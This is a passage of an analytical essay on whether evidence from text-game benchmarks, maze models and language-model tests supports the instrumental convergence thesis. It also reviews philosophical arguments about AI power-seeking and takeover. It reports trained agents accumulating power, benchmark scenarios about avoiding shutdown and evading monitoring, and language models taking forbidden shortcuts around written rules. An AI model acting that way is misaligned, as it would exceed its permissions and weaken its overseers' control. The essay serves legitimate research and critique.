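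The brass lantern earns nothing, but a player who wanders the caves in the dark soon gets eaten by a monster. If the caves were lit, the player could leave the lantern behind and lose no points, so the lantern is instrumental. (The treasures have an instrumental part as well, because filling the case reveals the way to the end of the game.)

Zork isn't in MACHIAVELLI. It is one of 25 games by the publisher Infocom that Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) used to test language models in *TextQuests*. They measured progress by checkpoints, which are puzzles and milestones a player must get past to finish. They didn't use the games' own scores because, they argued, designers often meant points to reward exploration or make replaying worthwhile. With checkpoints, a treasure counts only if the story requires it.

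### A title, a bribe and an ally

Other gains are harder to classify. Suppose a wrestler earns 50 points by winning a championship match, and the title brings fame, which an annotator would probably label as social influence. If the game awards the points for holding the belt, the player can't earn them without the title. If it awards them for beating the champion, the player could earn them in a match with no belt at stake, and the fame is a by-product. But knocking someone out has a large physical impact, so the physical power is directly rewarded even when the fame isn't, and each label has to be tested separately.

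By contrast, a fortune that the player needs for a bribe is instrumental. Suppose an official opens a gate in return for the money, and an ending worth 50 points lies beyond it. The fortune is instrumental because the points would remain if the official opened the gate for free. If the author also awards points for the bribe, the fortune is still instrumental, because the first edit leaves the bribe available, but the game now directly rewards the player's influence over the official. The annotated power score adds the fortune and the influence together.

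An alliance can be both an achievement that earns points and a means of earning more. For example, a player might earn 20 points for befriending a mercenary, who then helps win a final battle worth 50.

| Gain | What earns points | G | G₁ | G₂ | Directly rewarded | Instrumental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship title | Holding the belt (50) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Championship title | Beating the champion (50) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
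| Fortune for a bribe | The ending beyond the gate (50) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Mercenary's friendship | Befriending (20), final battle (50) | 70 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

Most of the friendship's value in the last row comes from the battle, which seems to support the instrumental convergence thesis, but the agent may make friends because of the smaller reward, which arrives much sooner. Without those 20 points, an agent might never recruit the mercenary often enough to learn that the friendship helps in battle.

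### How authors set the points

Choice of Games, a publisher of interactive novels, released at least three of the ten games that Mujtaba and colleagues used: Slammed!, MetaHuman Inc. and Battlemage: Magic by Mail (presumably the game that the benchmark lists as Battlemage). According to the publisher's guide for authors, *Achievements in ChoiceScript*, each game has 1,000 points to divide among at most 100 achievements, each worth no more than 100 points. The author writes a name, value and description for each achievement, then places a command at the point in the story where the player earns it.

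The benchmark probably uses these points. If the reward-only agents' achievement score is a count of achievements, their share of the points comes to about 21 out of 1,000 per achievement, which is plausible under the publisher's rules.

The guide has no instruction to reward power or any other theme. According to the guide, the purpose of achievements is to encourage players to find them. In *What are the uses of points in the game?*, a thread on the publisher's forum, players call the point values arbitrary and up to the author, though several think harder or rarer achievements tend to be worth more. One of them asks why authors also give points for epilogues if that is the case.

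If points do roughly follow difficulty, power can become useful even if no author intended to reward it. Some achievements may be hard because they need a strong wrestler or a rich company. An agent that trains on points then has a reason to build strength or money, which would count as instrumental under the removal test. Other achievements are hard because they need an odd combination of choices, and power may not help with those.

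The limit of 100 points also means that an agent can't score well by pursuing one large reward. It has to collect many small ones, some of which conflict. In the guide's example, killing a dragon earns 100 points and romancing it without killing it earns 50. The guide also shows how to add an achievement for doing both, which takes at least two playthroughs. Killing the dragon would count as directly rewarded physical power under the test, even though it may not make the hero more able to do anything else.

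### Slammed!

In *Slammed!* the player is a wrestler who dreams of becoming the sport's biggest star. Fabulich (2013) writes in the publisher's announcement, *Choice of Games Presents “SLAMMED!” Interactive Fiction Smacks Down Pro Wrestling*, that sometimes "the only way to win is to lose, spectacularly". In *Slammed! (Paolo Chikiamco / Choice of Games)* (2015), the critic Emily Short names the conflict between career and personal loyalty as one of the game's themes.

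Some of the achievements fit that description. In *Slammed! (Spoilers)*, another thread on the forum, a player asks for help with ten of them. The two worth the most points, at 30 each, are for unleashing one's rage on a rival and crossing a line to destroy "the best". Losing to the rival on the grandest stage and having one's heart broken there each earn 20 points. Getting a second chance and failing again earns 10.

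Roughly sorted, 75 of the 175 points go to attacks on other characters, 80 to defeat, heartbreak or loneliness, and 20 to an unresolved love triangle. These ten achievements aren't a fair sample, because they are the ones this player hadn't yet earned. Someone who plays to win will already have most of the achievements for winning, so the full list probably rewards success more than these ten do. Elsewhere in *Slammed! (Spoilers)*, for example, a player mentions an achievement for defeating a wrestler called Prototype.

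Players also describe achievements that gaining power would hinder. One requires the player to be disliked by another character, get fired and return as a masked fighter. Another reportedly requires a low score for ring awareness, one of the wrestler's skills. Goodwill and skill have negative instrumental value here because a player who has them can't earn the points.

An even stranger achievement, Lonely Warrior, requires the player to end the game alone and looking for closure. The player must have no love interest but must be on reasonably good terms with the rival. That relationship is a means to an ending that nobody would describe as powerful. An agent that built the relationship to reach this ending would be doing what the thesis predicts, on a very small scale.

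### MetaHuman Inc. and Battlemage

In *MetaHuman Inc.*, the player is the chief executive of a company that sells superpowers. The publisher's announcement lists manipulating the share price and becoming "the most powerful human being in the world" among the game's attractions (Fabulich, 2015). An achievement for becoming that person would reward power directly, as in the Richest in the Harbour version of the harbour story, but the announcement is an advertisement and doesn't give the conditions for any achievement. It also describes a player who embezzles enough money and power to flee the country, for whom the money is a means of escape.

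Players' advice gives a better idea of how the game works. In the forum thread *MetaHuman Inc*, someone asks how to defeat the Surgeons, the enemy in the ending. Another player replies that a character called Nemesis will help if the company has hired him, and that they got the achievement this way. A player who could defeat the Surgeons without Nemesis would still earn the points, so hiring him is instrumental for that achievement. This is about as clear an example as the benchmark's games offer. Nemesis also kills someone partway through the story, so an agent that wants him only as an ally can increase both its power and the harm done.

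The evidence from money in the same game is less clear. One experienced player calls outside investments "sucker bets" and says that money spent on research pays back faster and raises the share price. If an achievement depends on the share price, spending on research helps to reach it, but that goal is itself another kind of economic power. This is weaker evidence for convergence than money that helps with an unrelated goal, such as rescuing a friend.

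*MetaHuman Inc.* also rewards failure. A player who fights the final battle badly enough is stranded on the Surgeons' home world, finds a time machine, returns to the start of the story and earns an achievement. If the benchmark's version keeps this loop, an agent could earn points by losing and then collect power labels from a second playthrough, so the defeat would raise its annotated power. Hardcore Gamer, a games site, notes that the game's achievements often require players to resolve situations in specific ways, so the most successful executive won't necessarily have the most points.

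*Battlemage* (Duffy, 2021), the announcement for *Magic by Mail*, offers the player a choice of becoming a loyal squire, a powerful battlemage or ruler of the realm, and mentions using intrigue and betrayal to gain power. Learning magic may help the player win tournaments, which would make it a means to an end. But a careless player suffers from "Arcane Corruption", which eventually puts the magic in control. A corrupted mage could have high labels for physical power but few choices left, like the king with only one possible ending.

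All three games let players gain power, and two of them advertise this. But players of *Slammed!* and *MetaHuman Inc.* report a mixture of points for using force, points that power helps them reach, and points for losing. Labeling each game as rewarding power or not would hide this mixture. It would be more useful to classify each achievement separately, which would require applying the test to everything on the full lists.

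### How 30 games came out of 134

Pan and colleagues picked 30 test games, out of 134, in which agents trained to maximise reward did badly on the measures of behaviour, because points and harms went together. Those measures include power scores.

Choosing games this way can produce a high average even if reward-only agents have no overall tendency to gain power. Suppose their scores across the 134 games form a bell curve centred on 100, with a standard deviation of 50. The trained agent would gain less power than a random player in half the games, yet the 30 highest scores would still average about 167. That is close to the 164 that the reward-only agents averaged in the 2025 retraining, but the match is a coincidence because the standard deviation is made up. Pan and colleagues also didn't simply choose the games with the highest power scores.

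The retraining removes part of this problem. If a game had made the list only because one training run happened to turn out violent, new agents should have scored nearer to 100, but Mujtaba and colleagues' new agents still averaged well above it. Allowing for the large differences between games, this suggests that something about these stories leads reward-trained agents to scenes with high power labels. We can't infer from these results how many of the other 104 stories would do the same.

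Mujtaba and colleagues chose the ten games for the retraining through a second round of selection. To save training time, they dropped two games with more than 2,000 scenarios, presumably counting only those where the player has a choice. They then found the most frequent kinds of wrongdoing in each remaining game and kept the ten games that together covered the broadest range. They also excluded any game that lacked even one of their ten kinds of wrongdoing. A game in which nobody kills, steals or spies would therefore have been excluded, however it awarded points.

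This is a sensible way to build a benchmark for *reducing* harm. If a game's highest-scoring route is also harmless, a reward-only agent already behaves well, and a method for improving its behaviour has nothing to improve. The split also shows whether predictions about harm carry over to unfamiliar stories. Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers on other games in the collection to predict which options involve killing, deception and so on, then used them on the test games.

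This evidence doesn't help establish how often points and power go together, because the researchers selected games for something close to that pattern. Similarly, a doctor studying a fever treatment recruits people with fevers, so the patient list can't be used to estimate how many people in the city are ill. Bostrom's thesis concerns a wide range of final goals, so it matters whether the pattern holds in most of the 134 games or only in the selected ones. Scores for the same kind of agent in the other 104 games would help to settle this.

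They wouldn't show why points and power go together. Violence may give players access to later chapters, or a game's author may have assigned 100 points to killing a dragon, and the selection rule allows both kinds of game. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to vary the reward within one game.

### Do stories mirror the world?

Defenders of the evidence can reply that game authors have reasons for what they reward. Authors know from experience that money, titles and allies help with all sorts of plans, so if they attach points to these things, the points are themselves a sign that power is useful. The distinction between directly rewarded and instrumental power would then matter much less, since authors would be rewarding power directly because it is instrumental in real life.

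This argument has some merit, but it conflates what money does in the story, such as paying for a ship, with what earns points. An author who wants the story to resemble the world has to make money buy things, but doesn't have to add an achievement for being rich. If the plot does resemble the world, money should be useful without the achievement, and the removal test would find an instrumental part. If the test finds only a directly rewarded part, the realism of the story doesn't make that part instrumental.

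The games' writers also have reasons to depart from the real world. They are writing entertainment, and the publisher wants achievements that people enjoy hunting for. *Paolo Chikiamco's Slammed*, a review in SPAG, describes *Slammed!* as a power fantasy in which a woman can rise to the top as easily as a man. The critic finds this "in a sense awesome", but also thinks that it dodges a major issue about wrestling. The game differs from the real world in who can get power and how easily, which is close to what the defenders need it to portray accurately.

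Stories can also distort in the other direction. Many punish ambition, as *Battlemage* does with its corruption, and an author who wants players to play again has a reason to reward opposite endings. These tendencies may not cancel out.

Even if the games' writers are right about the world, their scoring only shows what they believe. A researcher could learn this without training an agent, by counting the points the achievement lists give for wealth and conquest. That would be a survey of human opinion, which was already the source of Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. Writers and players also have fairly similar human wants, while the thesis is supposed to cover agents with much stranger ones.

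So the reply changes the claim from one about agents to one about the people who choose their rewards. The new claim has some practical interest because people also write the reward functions for AI systems outside games. If they habitually reward profit, market share or victory, they may get agents that seek power even if instrumental convergence is false. But the remedy would be to reward something else, and the thesis matters largely because it implies that this might not be enough.

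The resemblance between stories and the world does matter when we generalize from the games. Nemesis is useful against the Surgeons because an author wrote him that way. An agent that learned to hire him only for the battle would show that reward training can find an instrumental use for an ally when the author has written one into the story. Concluding that allies are useful to agents in general requires assuming that the author's world works enough like ours, and the agent's score is no evidence that it does.

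## Experiments that could separate the explanations

The game agents were trained on only one reward function in each of ten environments, and a human author chose all ten, whereas the theorem about optimal policies concerns most reward functions in a single environment. More playthroughs by the same agents wouldn't show whether the game results hold for most reward functions, because the agents would still be pursuing the same ten sets of points.

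The goals a game's author chooses are also a poor sample of possible goals. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the reward functions people specify often mix ends with means, because people's beliefs about how to achieve their goals distort what they reward. To test whether money in a game is useful for goals other than those its author chose, a researcher would have to change which outcomes earn points.

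### Redrawing the points

One experiment would keep every scene and choice in a game, change where the game awards points, and train an agent from scratch. Doing this with 30 arrangements of points would produce 30 agents with different goals in the same world. Nobody seems to have tried this with the MACHIAVELLI games.

Shuffling the values of the existing achievements would be easy but might not change much. In *Slammed!*, some achievements are worth the same number of points, so swapping their values does nothing. The achievements would also stay where the author put them, so if a game had achievements only for conquest, every shuffle would still reward conquest.

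A better experiment would attach points to randomly drawn scenes. Some draws would still reward power directly, by putting points on a coronation or a theft. A stricter version would draw only from scenes whose power labels are all zero, so that an agent could gain annotated power only in scenes that earn no points. Drawing only from endings would most closely match the theorem about long-run outcomes.

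The trained agents also need a better comparison than random clicking, such as agents that take the quickest route to a randomly chosen ending. If only endings earn points, and their values are drawn at random, each ending is the best one equally often. Over many draws, agents that learned perfectly would therefore finish in each ending about equally often (discounting would favour the nearer ones a little), and should collect about as much power as the agents sent to random endings. If the trained agents collected much less, they probably failed to learn, and if they collected much more, they gained power that their goals didn't require.

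The harbour story, with invented numbers, can illustrate what the three explanations predict. Suppose a playthrough collects 30 units of annotated power if the player buys a ship and 10 if not, and both kinds of playthrough last equally long. Random clicking leads to a ship one time in eight, so the random average is 12.5 units. An agent that always buys the ship scores 240.

If power is instrumental, the ship should lead to most of the endings, say eight out of ten. Agents trained on redrawn endings would then buy the ship in eight draws out of ten and score 208 on average. If the author instead awarded points for owning a ship, the ship might lead to only two endings out of ten. The agent trained on the author's points would still score 240, but the agents trained on redrawn endings would average 112.

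In the tavern version, every scene carries one unit of power. Seven in eight random players die after 10 scenes, and the rest last for 30. Eight of the ten endings come at scene 30 and the other two at scene 10. Agents trained on redrawn endings would again average 208, where the random average is 100, but only because their games last longer. They would have no more power per scene than a random player.

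| Explanation | Score on the author's points | Average score on redrawn endings | Same, per scene | POWER after the original agent's choice | POWER after the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental power | 240 | 208 | 208 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Directly rewarded power | 240 | 112 | 112 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Longer playthroughs | 240 | 208 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The last two columns assume that each ending's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so a branch with eight endings has a POWER of 8/9 and one with two endings has a POWER of 2/3. Formal POWER and annotated power agree about the ship in the first row and disagree in the second. In the third row, staying out of the tavern keeps more endings open, as one would expect from the theorem, but this is evidence about survival rather than money.

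Real games would give messier results, and one extreme score could raise the average across the sampled reward functions. Testing a claim about most reward functions therefore requires counting how many of the sampled functions led the agent to gain more power than the comparison agents.

Poor exploration is a bigger problem. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli imagine moving the only reward in Montezuma's Revenge from the first state to the end of the game, where most methods of the time would never find it. In a text game, an agent that never found its points would keep clicking more or less at random and score about 100, just as it would if power were useless for its goal.

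Throwing out the failed agents wouldn't solve this, because the remaining draws would mostly be those with points near the start. A researcher could instead use a map of the game to calculate the best policy for each draw. If the calculated policy gained power and the trained agent didn't, the training would be at fault. The map would have to include details like the player's money, which could make it very large.

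The training itself looks feasible. Mujtaba and colleagues trained each agent in several hours on a single graphics card. At five hours each, 30 draws in each of ten games would take 1,500 hours, or about two months on one card.

### Putting a price on power

The nearest existing evidence comes from agents that kept the author's points but had a reason to avoid power. For the same ten games, Mujtaba and colleagues trained *penalised agents*, using a method from the 2023 benchmark called an artificial conscience. A classifier reads each option and scores it for immorality, harm to others and power-seeking. The agent then ranks the options by an adjusted Q-value:

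Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ × (1 if the classifier's score for a is above a threshold, otherwise 0)

Here λ is the size of the deduction, and each of the three scores has its own λ and threshold. The deductions were 1, 1 and 2.

Suppose that robbing the harbourmaster has a Q-value of 8.1, and that looking for work has a Q-value of 7.3 because it leads to the island one choice later. A penalty of 2 lowers the theft to 6.1, so the agent looks for work. But if there is no work on the quay and the other options are worth nothing, the agent still steals. A modest penalty therefore stops the agent from taking power only when it has an alternative that is worth nearly as much.

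In the games, the penalty removed most of the extra power and reduced points only slightly. Annotated power fell from 163.67 for the reward-only agents to 106.31 for the penalised agents, eliminating about 90% of the excess over random play. Points fell from 29.67% to 27.65%. Since random play earns 11.98%, the penalised agents kept about 89% of the reward-only agents' gain over random play in points, and about 93% of the gain in achievements.

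The reward-only agents apparently didn't need most of their extra power to earn most of their points. If they had, whether because the games rewarded power directly or because it led to rewards elsewhere, losing the power should have meant losing the points too. The penalty was probably also small. If the Q-values are in game points, and a single achievement can be worth up to 100, then deductions of 1 or 2 would change the agent's choice only where the alternative was nearly as good.

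An agent penalised for seeking power could score as many points as one trained on reward alone, even if the game rewarded power directly. For example, a game might award 50 points for conquering a city and 50 for making peace with it, but let the player do only one. A reward-only agent could learn either, while the penalised agent would learn to make peace and still earn 50 points.

It also doesn't show that power was useless as a means, since something can be useful without being necessary. An agent that reaches the island a few scenes late earns the same number of points but has a lower discounted return, so the loss of points may understate what the penalised agents gave up.

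The penalised agents were also far from powerless. Their score of 106 means they gained slightly more power than random players did, and they earned 2.3 times as many points. The power total would be the same for a penalised agent that picked up money and bought the ship as for a random player that picked up the same amount and never spent it.

The four kinds of power didn't fall equally. The penalised agents kept about a quarter of the excess in money, at 112.67, but only 3% of the excess in social influence, at 102.04. Money may have been harder to do without in these stories, or harder for the classifier to spot. With ten games, the difference could also be chance.

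The small number of games also weakens the main result, because the whole fall in the average score could have come from one game. If nine of the reward-only agents scored 107 and the tenth scored 674, their average would be 163.7. If the penalty then brought the tenth agent down to 100 and left the rest unchanged, the average would fall to 106.3. These invented scores reproduce both of the real averages, and they vary by about as much as the real scores for the separate kinds of power.

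It's also unclear which part of the penalty made the agents seek less power, since it covered immorality and harm as well as power. The thresholds for the three scores were −3, −3 and −8. If these are log-odds, as the raw outputs of such classifiers often are, then −3 corresponds to a probability of about 5% and −8 to about 0.03%. Almost any option would exceed the last threshold and be penalized, and deducting the same amount from every option doesn't change their order. If −8 was the threshold for power, the agents may have avoided power mainly because they were avoiding harm, since the two often occur together in these games.

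### Steering without retraining

Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the reward-only agent's training alone and interferes with its choices during play. It blends two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_label(a)

P_agent comes from the reward-only agent's Q-values. P_label comes from a classifier and favours options that seem low in one chosen label, such as killing or money, or high in that label if the sign is reversed. α sets how much weight the classifier has in the choice. In the table, "away" and "towards" give the direction of steering, and the figures for steered agents are averages over agents with different target labels.

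| Agent | Points (%) | Annotated power | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward-only | 29.67 | 163.67 | 162.05 |
| Penalised | 27.65 | 106.31 | 105.70 |
| Steered away, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 96.4 | 100.1 |
| Steered away, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 103.1 | 106.0 |
| Steered towards, α = 0.2 | 19.3 | 108.8 | 107.8 |

At α = 0.5, the steered agents had slightly less power than a random player, but they kept only about a fifth of the gain in points. Mujtaba and colleagues describe a necessary trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour, but the results for the penalised agents suggest that much of it comes from the steering method. The penalised agents trained with the penalty in place and had thousands of steps to find other ways to score points. A steered agent learned its route before the steering was applied, so when the classifier pushes it onto another branch, it has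 to rely on Q-values for scenes it may hardly have visited.

The light steering at α = 0.2 is more revealing, because steering towards a label had almost the same effect as steering away from it. Either way, the agents lost about 10 percentage points and most of their extra power. Even agents steered towards power and wrongdoing ended up with far less of both than unsteered agents.

So steering the agents at all mattered more than the direction in which they were steered. In a playthrough of 130 choices, the classifier decides about 26 of them at α = 0.2, and one wrong choice may be enough to lose a route that took thousands of steps to learn. The reward-only agents' power seems to have depended on following a long sequence of choices without interruption.

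That would make sense if the sequence involved saving up for something, but also if the agents were stuck in loops of scenes with high power labels, since any push can get an agent out of a loop. The change in spread fits the loop explanation. For physical power, the standard deviation across games was 193 for reward-only agents and 8 for agents steered at α = 0.5, as if a few extreme playthroughs had disappeared.

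Loops in one or two games can't fully explain the results, though. Mujtaba and colleagues found statistically significant falls in physical power, social influence and well-being, while the fall in money wasn't significant. For scores with skewed distributions, they used a rank-based test, which limits the influence of a single extreme game.

Stronger steering towards power raises another doubt about what the reward-only agents were doing. At α = 0.8, agents steered towards the power labels averaged only 112.9, even though a classifier was picking out options that looked powerful at nearly every step. Agents that ignored the labels and pursued points reached 164. The classifiers' frequent false alarms explain some of this gap, but it still suggests that the reward-only agents got their scores by following a course through the story on which more power labels came up, rather than by taking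 whatever power was available.

### Random goals in a maze

Researchers have already varied the reward function on a much simpler map. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, used a maze with 31 open cells and two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. They drew each agent's rewards at random and independently. The human agent learned its best policies alone in the maze. The AI agent then learned its best response to each policy, while the human agent could no longer adapt.

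Harris and simonsdsuo calculated both agents' POWER for all 961 combinations of positions. In one comparison, the human agent stayed in the same cell while the AI agent moved from a corridor to a junction, where it could move in more directions. The human agent's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.653.

The same pattern held across the maze. With γ = 0.1, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.54, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were unrelated. With γ = 0.99, the correlation was weaker, at about −0.32. When the researchers added a rule that the agents couldn't share a cell, it was about −0.45 for both values of γ. Under that rule, the far-sighted AI agent had the most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor.

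Unlike the text-game studies, the maze study rules out direct reward as an explanation for its result, because no author decided where the rewards went. An open corridor is valuable to the human agent because it leads to many cells that might hold a large reward.

However, it measures how good the positions are on average, not how often the agents go there. Turner and colleagues' counterexample shows that the best route to a particular goal can lead away from POWER. The AI agent also had a built-in advantage because it learned second, against an opponent that couldn't respond. The maze contains nothing like money or allies, so the result is about position and freedom of movement.

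### Language models and useful shortcuts

A researcher can change a language model's goal by changing the prompt. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or evading monitoring.

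The results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran the scenarios on six versions of the model Qwen3 and added one of two short instructions to the end of each prompt. When the instruction was to put uninterrupted completion of the task first and preserve the ability to act, a second model classified 81.69% of the answers from the 30-billion-parameter Instruct version as proposing or endorsing instrumental behaviour. The rate fell to 2.82% when the instruction was to be open and comply with human overrides.

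The high figure is weak evidence about the thesis, because the instruction asked for the means that an agent is supposed to discover for itself. An achievement for being the richest in the harbour has the same problem. A better test would change the final task without mentioning the means. The low figure partly reflects refusals, which rose from 12.68% to 19.72% of answers. Hoscilowicz also warns against reading much into differences of a few percentage points, since the set is small and the judging is automatic. The scenarios test only what a model writes.

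*Instrumental Choices*, by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, tested the actions of ten language models. It gave them seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that normally broke a written rule. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, so the model had to find it among the files and tools. Each model attempted eight variants of every task, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked what had changed on the system.

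The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 runs. The overall average therefore describes few of the models or tasks well, as with the average over ten text games.

The comparisons between variants matter more here than the overall rate. Two variants permitted the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one. When it didn't help, the rate was 7.6 percentage points lower, a difference of about 16 of the 210 runs in a variant. This resembles the second edit in the removal test, because the action is still available but no longer useful for the task. If the models had taken the shortcut out of habit or because they liked that kind of action, its usefulness shouldn't have mattered so much.

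Blocking the official procedure had a larger effect, raising the rate by 15.7 points, or about 33 runs, compared with the same task when the procedure was open. Even then, the models completed only 12% of the tasks, so they usually did not take the forbidden route. Telling them that success was critical had no comparable effect. This is expected if usefulness drives the behaviour, because higher stakes don't make a shortcut work better.

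In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues retested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, with the official procedure blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers let them finish the task by reporting the obstacle, this fell to 4 of 18, as expected if an honest alternative makes the shortcut less useful. But a simple reminder to report obstacles and respect the rules, which didn't change what counted as finishing, also reduced it to 4 of 18.

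These tasks give better evidence of instrumental behaviour than the text-game scores do, but over a narrower range. Some of the shortcuts involve resources or resisting shutdown, while others are just convenient ways around a procedure. The usefulness comparison also concerns shortcuts that the rules allowed, so it doesn't show that models break rules whenever doing so is useful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say the behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, because they can't observe the models' goals.

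Text-game researchers could make the same comparison by keeping the game author's scoring unchanged, adding a fisherman who takes anyone to the island for free, and training a new agent from scratch. If the old agent robbed the harbourmaster only to pay for a ship, the new agent should have no reason to rob her. If the game awards points for the money itself, the new agent should still learn to rob her.

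## How strong a convergence claim the evidence can bear on

The fisherman experiment could show that an agent robbed the harbourmaster only to pay for a ship. But people who fear AI because of the instrumental convergence thesis rely on the much broader claim that future systems with all sorts of goals would try to take power from humanity.

Thorstad separates three claims that often go under the same name:

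- *Usefulness*: certain things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Disempowerment*: those agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

Thorstad calls the usefulness, pursuit and disempowerment claims Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, respectively. Bostrom's sentence states the usefulness claim and presents the pursuit claim as following from it, but the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on the disempowerment claim. Thorstad observes that several later papers mention only usefulness when they define instrumental convergence. A reader who agrees that money is useful can therefore seem to have accepted the pursuit and disempowerment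 claims as well.

### Useful compared with what?

Games can support the usefulness claim fairly directly. If money was instrumental in a game, it was useful for one goal, and training agents under many different scoring schemes could show that it was useful for most goals. It doesn't matter whether the agents wanted anything, because the claim is only about what would help. Someone with a complete description of the game could establish the claim without training an agent.

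"Raise the chances" leaves open what the chances are being compared with. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. In the harbour story, if a player who clicks at random reaches the island one time in eight, the harbourmaster's money greatly improves that player's chances, but it doesn't help a player who would otherwise have earned the fare on the quay. The removal test avoids this problem by comparing the best possible play with and without the money, but someone with a different account of promotion could choose another comparison.

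### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow argues against Bostrom's inference by pointing out that hardly anyone tries to become a billionaire, even though a billion dollars would help most people with most of their plans. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the attempt requires, how likely it is to fail, and what else one could be doing. Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals. He could use the money from a bank robbery, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

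Gallow then tests the pursuit claim with Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent with random desires. Gallow assigns each complete way the world could go a random number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent, and their distributions are symmetric around the same average. Each way the world could go includes how Sia achieves an outcome as well as the outcome itself, so reaching the island on stolen money and reaching it on honest wages get separate numbers.

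In any one-off choice between two options with different consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. But a bias can arise in a sequence of choices. Suppose a game offers one prize a day for five days and ends when Sia takes one. The first prize has only a one in five chance of being Sia's favourite, so there is an 80% chance that waiting is better. Gallow finds three such biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires (in many simple cases), and towards choices that allow more choices later. There is no general bias towards survival, better cognition, better technology or resources.

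The bias towards later choices resembles the theorem about keeping options open, but Gallow doesn't think it amounts to self-preservation. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing allows more choices later, though it may kill her, and an agent that fixes its whole plan in advance will probably play. Gallow also warns that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

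Defenders of the thesis have answered this in two ways. A commenter on an online draft of Gallow's paper objected that the models contain no actions like gaining resources, which matter because they improve an agent's later position. The commenter proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers that runs for a million steps, where agents have random goals over the world's whole history and resources give them more control over the numbers. The commenter expected most agents to gather resources early and spend them later. That seems plausible, but the model stipulates that resources bring control, much as a game's author stipulates that coins buy ships. The commenter also didn't calculate how often gathering resources would be worth the delay.

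*The Veto Variable* points out that even Gallow's analysis leaves biases towards keeping one's desires and having more choices, but the paper's own argument doesn't depend on them. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting down early sets it back, regardless of what most other goals would favour. This is a good argument about survival, and it applies to any text game with points in the late chapters. It doesn't provide a similarly direct reason to seek money or influence.

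The game results can lend some support to the pursuit claim, because reward-only agents did end up with more annotated power. But these agents had unusually little reason to hold back. If a robbery failed, a reward-only agent lost some points in one playthrough out of hundreds or thousands, and it had no scruples. Mujtaba and colleagues' penalised agents, whose penalty worked somewhat like a scruple, lost most of the extra power but few of the points. The ten games are very different, so this result needs caution, but it fits Thorstad's objection that a modest competing consideration can be enough to stop an agent from pursuing something useful.

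### When power can't be ranked

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of probability distributions over final outcomes. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly chosen goals. He assumes very little about those goals: shuffling the values of the outcomes doesn't change how likely a set of goals is, and any set of goals is possible except indifference to every outcome.

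If one position offers every distribution that another does, and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the second's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Money might extend the range in this way if it improved the odds of any plan, though Tarsney admits that this requires much idealisation.

Gallow thinks results of this kind may be empty. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends, then power gained without giving anything up is useful by definition, but so are birthday candles gained that way. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get a range that is wider in every direction.

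But real choices usually close some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses two options that can be pictured as characters in a game whose story has four endings. A spy can rule out any one ending, leaving the other three equally likely. A judge can make any one ending three times as likely as each of the others, giving it a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. The player can win over only one of the two characters.

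| The player's goal | Expected value with the spy | Expected value with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Three endings worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One ending worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A player who is easy to please should choose the spy for protection from the one bad ending, while one who is hard to please needs the judge. We can't usefully say which ally gives more power without knowing something about the goals. In general, the spy is better when the two middling endings are together worth more than the best and worst together. If the values are independent uniform draws, that happens exactly half the time.

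Tarsney concludes that convergence is real but may often predict little. The exception is when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Whatever an agent's goal, absolute power is at least as good as any other position, so most agents would want it unless the attempt required a large sacrifice or they were already doing well. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

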